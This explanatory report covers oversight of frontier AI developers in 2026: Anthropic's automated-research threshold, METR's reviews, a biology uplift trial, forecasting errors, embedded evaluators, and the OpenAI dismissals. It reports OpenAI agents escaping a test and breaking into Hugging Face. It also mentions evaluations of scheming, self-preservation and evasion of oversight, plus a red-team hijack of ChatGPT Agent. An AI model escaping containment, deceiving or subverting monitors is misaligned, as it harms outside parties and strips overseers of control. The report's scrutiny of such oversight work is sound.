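Cotra summarises the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By then it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

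In August Anthropic said it had not reached the "early warning threshold" for automated research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it kept its rating of the risk from such research at "low", but with less confidence than before because models were scoring near the top of its best tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In the document it filed for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

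This disagreement comes partly from the word "fastest". METR's baseline was the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year on average but by 12 a year in its best sustained stretch, then a rise of 19 points a year is 1.9 times the average and 1.6 times the best. An outsider and a developer could honestly reach different answers from the same data if they used different baselines.

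In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. By the autumn, METR thought roughly this was happening, as staff told its team that AI mainly helped human researchers and did not yet replace them.

Readers cannot check most of the case for this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how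 to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied for the company the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, but a weaker one for withholding how uncertain the August estimate was, since rivals would learn nothing from it. McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stood against its policy.

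### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, the developers gave the more alarming assessment when they adopted the precautionary safeguards of 2025 described above. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then tested how much models of that period helped beginners with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for tasks that together simulated the steps of producing a virus.

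The main outcome was completion of the whole workflow. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. By a standard calculation, the completion rate with AI could have been anywhere from 9 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than the rate without it. As a ratio, novices with AI could have been anywhere from about a fifth as likely to finish as those without it to nearly three times as likely. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a three in ten chance of detecting it.

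The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), which suggests some benefit. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The average effect in this trial does not refute the developers' precautionary classifications. A developer that adds safeguards unless it can rule out serious help would still have to add them, because the trial's estimated range includes a large benefit. The trial also tested beginners, so it provides little evidence about how much a model could help a trained biologist or a well-funded group. Its models date from mid-2025, and the result does not show what later ones can do.

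The laboratory trial weakens the inference from written tests to practical danger. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans of those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of those without it. Models have much of the knowledge needed to write a plan, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when a culture is going wrong. The novices in the laboratory trial may also have been poor at getting help from the models, in which case the trial measured how much AI helped beginners, not the most it could help. The laboratory trial is still better evidence than the written one of what an untrained person could have done in 2025.

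### Forecasters with no model to sell

The Forecasting Research Institute has pooled predictions from many experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), who gain nothing from a developer's results. In 2025 it checked some of the predictions from a tournament it had run in 2022. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the results AI went on to achieve.

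| AI result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 44 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 chance in 30,000. That would be strong evidence of poor forecasting if the four results were independent, but they were not, because faster general progress in AI would raise all of them together. The forecasters may therefore have made one mistake that counted four times. Nearly everyone shared it, so pooling their estimates did not correct it.

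A separate study by the Institute in 2025 found that forecasters also underestimated AI in biology. Asked when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problems, both groups gave median answers of 2030 or later. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Hong's trial suggests that such a result is a weaker guide to practical laboratory work than it might seem, so forecasters who misjudge a benchmark may not have misjudged the danger by as much.

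The pattern continued in 2026, when the Institute itself wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Individuals have underestimated it too. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

None of these forecasters had a reason to want a low estimate, but they relied on the same evidence, mostly published results from released models, and perhaps shared a habit of expecting trends to slow down. Adding more forecasters with the same evidence would not have corrected the median, just as adding more factory teams would not have helped in the earlier example.

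Because the panels record their forecasts, a reader can try to correct for past errors. Adding a fixed number of percentage points does not work near the top of a scale, so it is better to adjust the odds. Suppose a panel's median forecast for a set of benchmarks was a score of 50 per cent, which is odds of 1, and the models scored 73 per cent, which is odds of about 2.7. If the panel now forecasts 80 per cent on a new benchmark, which is odds of 4, the corrected odds are 4 × 2.7, or about 10.8, which is a score of about 92 per cent. This assumes that the panel will keep making the same mistake. Forecasters who read about their past errors may raise their own estimates, and a reader who corrects them again will overestimate the score.

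## Who checks AI developers, and on what terms?

METR could examine Anthropic's private estimates only because the company agreed. Most outside checks on AI developers also depend on the developer's consent. These checks differ in how much the checker can see, from a nearly finished model to the company's internal records, and in who decides what the public learns.

### Testing the model

Developers often ask outside specialists to test a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4 and lets the teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, the teams tested how well the model could plan laboratory work, attack computer systems and work alone on long tasks, among other things.

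These testers see what a model does but little of how the developer trained it, and they may have very little time. In 2025 some had less than a week to test a new OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, relaying a Financial Times report. Short deadlines tend to make a model look safer than it is.

Nobody needs a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *Featured Research* lists its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, and its tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement.

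Government institutes also test models before release under voluntary agreements. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published the results of their first joint test, which evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model scored below human experts on biology questions but sometimes beat them when it had bioinformatics tools, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

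In 2025 the American institute, now called CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought attackers could not use them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team then combined the flaws with another kind of attack and took control about half the time. If the team had stopped at its first verdict, it would have underestimated the flaws, just as a tester can underestimate a model by giving up on it too early.

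Rival developers have a strong motive to find fault with each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and each published its findings that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's models made up facts, schemed or gave in to attempts to bypass their safeguards.

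Most of this testing concerned what the models tend to do rather than what they can do, although Anthropic also tested whether OpenAI's models could undermine safety tests and oversight. Both companies tested models that were already public, so neither had to expose its next one. The exercise therefore cannot show whether developers underrate the dangerous capabilities of their unreleased models. Rivals that expect to test each other again may also go easy on each other, and both gain if the public trusts the industry.

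### Reviewing the developer's argument

When outsiders review a risk report, they examine the developer's argument that its models are safe enough, and the developer gives them some of the unpublished evidence behind that argument. According to its own list, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In its updated review of the February 2026 report, METR accepted the conclusion about automated research but published its view that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

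METR published both its original review and the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how the reviewers' opinion changed after they heard from the company.

A reviewer can find a gap in an argument more easily than a fact the developer left out. Much of the evidence consists of the developer's own statements, which the reviewer must take on trust. The developer's managers also usually decide whether to invite a review at all. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, is a partial safeguard because it can ask for an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, as thezvi points out.

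METR has also assessed several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then, after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, a public report. It plans to repeat the assessment at intervals instead of waiting for a model release, because a developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before customers do.

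### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems, data or staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some of what they write. METR is in the top tier, where evaluators have similar publishing rights and much wider access.

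OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announced terms for three of them. The fourth, Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In the table, a dash marks a term that is unclear.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access to data and staff | Payment | Publishing and redaction |
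|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | — | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | None | Can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact set categories, and METR can object publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | One review | Limited | — | Needs Anthropic's approval |
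| Accenture at Anthropic | Testing models' abilities, safeguards and behaviour | — | More limited than METR's | Each company is committing at least $1 billion to new safeguards | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months | Selected models, training data and records. OpenAI chooses the interviewees | — | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential details, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
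| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and a test of OpenAI's monitoring | — | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | None | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | None, but OpenAI supplies the computing power | Can publish, with redactions, but nothing about internal-only models. Will list refused requests for access |
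| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examining models' internal workings to find faults during training | — | Internal models and systems | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

METR's embedded team at Anthropic can investigate the company generally, whereas each of OpenAI's assessors has a specific job. OpenAI has still agreed to let METR, one of those assessors, choose what to search for and which experiments to run on the selected training run.

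OpenAI's first round mostly covers how its models behave and whether its safeguards work. To judge how much a model could help someone make a weapon, the public still relies on OpenAI's own estimates and on the shorter tests before release. SecureBio's review at Anthropic comes closer to checking a capability estimate, but Anthropic controls whether the review is published.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving began well before the company brought in embedded evaluators and is separate from their work, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. The embedded team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

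### What the evaluators can tell the public

A developer's power to block a report matters less if readers know that a review is under way, because they can then learn something from silence. Suppose reviewers write an unfavourable report 70 per cent of the time when the developer has a serious problem, and 10 per cent of the time when it does not. The developer blocks half of the unfavourable reports, and a fifth of all reviews come to nothing for innocent reasons, such as staff leaving. The chances that readers hear nothing are then:

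with a problem: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 48 per cent

without a problem: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 24 per cent

Silence therefore doubles the odds that there is a problem, while a published unfavourable report would multiply them by seven. Anthropic has said publicly that SecureBio is reviewing the biology chapter, so a long silence would be evidence of a problem, but only for readers who know about the review.

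Redactions create a similar problem on a smaller scale, because readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing. The right to object publicly helps. METR can say that Anthropic has cut too much without revealing what it cut, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then judge how far to trust the rest, though they still can't see the missing evidence.

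An unusual restriction prevents Apollo from publishing anything based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, since an employee can be wrong about the company. But the most useful information an employee can offer is often unwritten, which makes it the hardest to establish another way.

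Transluce will study at least one internal-only OpenAI model but cannot publish the results. This restriction is the most serious one for anyone interested in capabilities, because evidence about released models alone can be out of date, as it was at Anthropic. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, so it may learn of problems that OpenAI's customers and the public don't hear about.

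### The Forum's minimum conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from 18 September. Its more than one hundred signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, who signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators gain influence and work if companies accept such conditions, so the letter also reflects a vested interest, though that does not make the conditions wrong.

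| The Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have editorial control, no other major business with the company and no pay that depends on their findings | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR and Transluce take no payment. Goodfire's position is less clear |
| Several organisations take part and can say how their conclusions differ | Only METR has this level of access | Four take part, mostly on different questions |
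| Evaluators disclose their methods and terms, can reach the board, and face only narrow, time-limited redactions | Redactions are narrow and open to public challenge | Transluce can go to a board committee, but cannot publish anything about internal-only models |
| The company cannot retaliate, and evaluators' funding is secure | METR's funding comes from elsewhere | The same is true of METR |
| Access matches that of senior risk staff | Close, apart from the model's architecture | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |

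METR can risk offending a developer more easily than a small contractor could, because donors had committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. But its work also depends on access that a developer can withdraw, however well funded METR is.

Accenture fits the first condition badly. Anthropic is bringing in Faculty, which is part of Accenture, to assess it, but Accenture and Anthropic also have a commercial agreement with a $1 billion commitment from each side, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty's engineers may be scrupulous, and their tests could still help Anthropic find faults. But a favourable verdict from Accenture is weaker evidence for the public than the same verdict from METR, because Accenture would lose more if its relationship with Anthropic deteriorated.

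Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it wants to remain independent, but OpenAI's researchers are still the main audience for its findings.

### What the critics say, and what the companies reply

The most common complaint is that OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what outsiders have missed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety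 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. This is reasonable for a first phase, and Transluce intends, by agreement with OpenAI, to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and offered narrower access in November.

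Time limits what an outsider can learn as much as permission does. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is an interested critic.

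METR also proposed a more extensive assessment of OpenAI's models than the company accepted, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement. A clean result would mean only that METR had found nothing serious in one training run under agreed limits.

Anthropic withholds information mainly for security and competitive reasons. Some details would help people misuse a model, and others would help rivals build one. The company is particularly careful with model architecture because its evaluators may also work with other developers, though it says it will try to share even that when an assessment really needs it. The security concern has some basis. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

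These reasons justify controlling where evaluators work and what they take out of the building. They are weaker grounds for choosing whom evaluators interview, because talking to an engineer is unlikely to make an evaluator much more dangerous if they can already read training data.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. Even examiners with legal powers did not stop German banks from understating their risks. Some critics cited by Tom's Hardware compare the evaluators to accountants paid by their clients, and argue that only state regulation is enough.

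### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR, and that the company put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

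Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company gave no further details (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), so an outsider has no good way to decide between the two accounts. The accounts may be partly compatible, because under a strict policy on sensitive information, an employee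 could break the rules by giving an evaluator all the help they wanted.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but it did not. On 22 October METR published a three-week study of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November OpenAI announced the new assessments. Korbak objected that these lacked employee-level access, and called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

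The researchers also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which could happen whichever account is true. Employees who aren't sure why three people lost their jobs may decide it is safest to give an assessor short answers. In its letter, the Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators and to let them speak to staff candidly and in private. The letter doesn't request the same protection for staff who speak to evaluators, which would be a sensible addition.

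### What the law requires

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

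A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any. California passed further laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Illinois has passed a law providing for annual audits. An annual audit may be worth little if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat.

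In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but those that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, with exceptions such as when a model is no riskier than one already assessed, or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

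In November 2026 California also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit comes after the harm and can take years, but a court can order a company to hand over documents, which no embedded evaluator can do.

### What a second evaluator adds

OpenAI has four assessors, but if each examines a different claim, only one assessor has checked each claim.

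Suppose a model has a serious fault. One such fault in five leaves no trace in the material the developer provides, so nobody who relies on that material will find it. Each evaluator independently finds three-quarters of the other faults. The table shows how often the public would hear about the fault if all the evaluators tested the same claim.

| Evaluators | Each publishes its own findings | They publish only what all of them agree on |
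|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 2 | 75 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 4 | 80 per cent | 25 per cent |

If evaluators can publish separately, adding a second one helps a good deal. A third or fourth helps much less, because no evaluator can find faults that don't show up in the material they are given, so wider access then helps more than another evaluator. If evaluators must agree on a joint statement, each one added, including the second, makes the public less likely to hear about a fault. The American agencies that negotiated a single figure for enemy strength in Vietnam had a similar arrangement.

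Separate publication also produces more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly reports a fault 5 per cent of the time, four independent evaluators will produce at least one false report about 19 per cent of the time. Readers therefore need the reasons behind each finding, and heavy redaction would make it hard to tell a false alarm from a real fault that only one evaluator was good enough to find.

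Two of OpenAI's assessments nearly overlap. Apollo will test a claim that strong evaluations do not lead the models to subvert their developers' intentions, and Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's evaluations detect deception. If Transluce finds those evaluations weak, any reassurance Apollo drew from them would lose much of its value. OpenAI could get more from the two teams by having both test the claim about subversion, having each submit its findings to the board's committee before seeing the other's, and letting both publish if they disagree.
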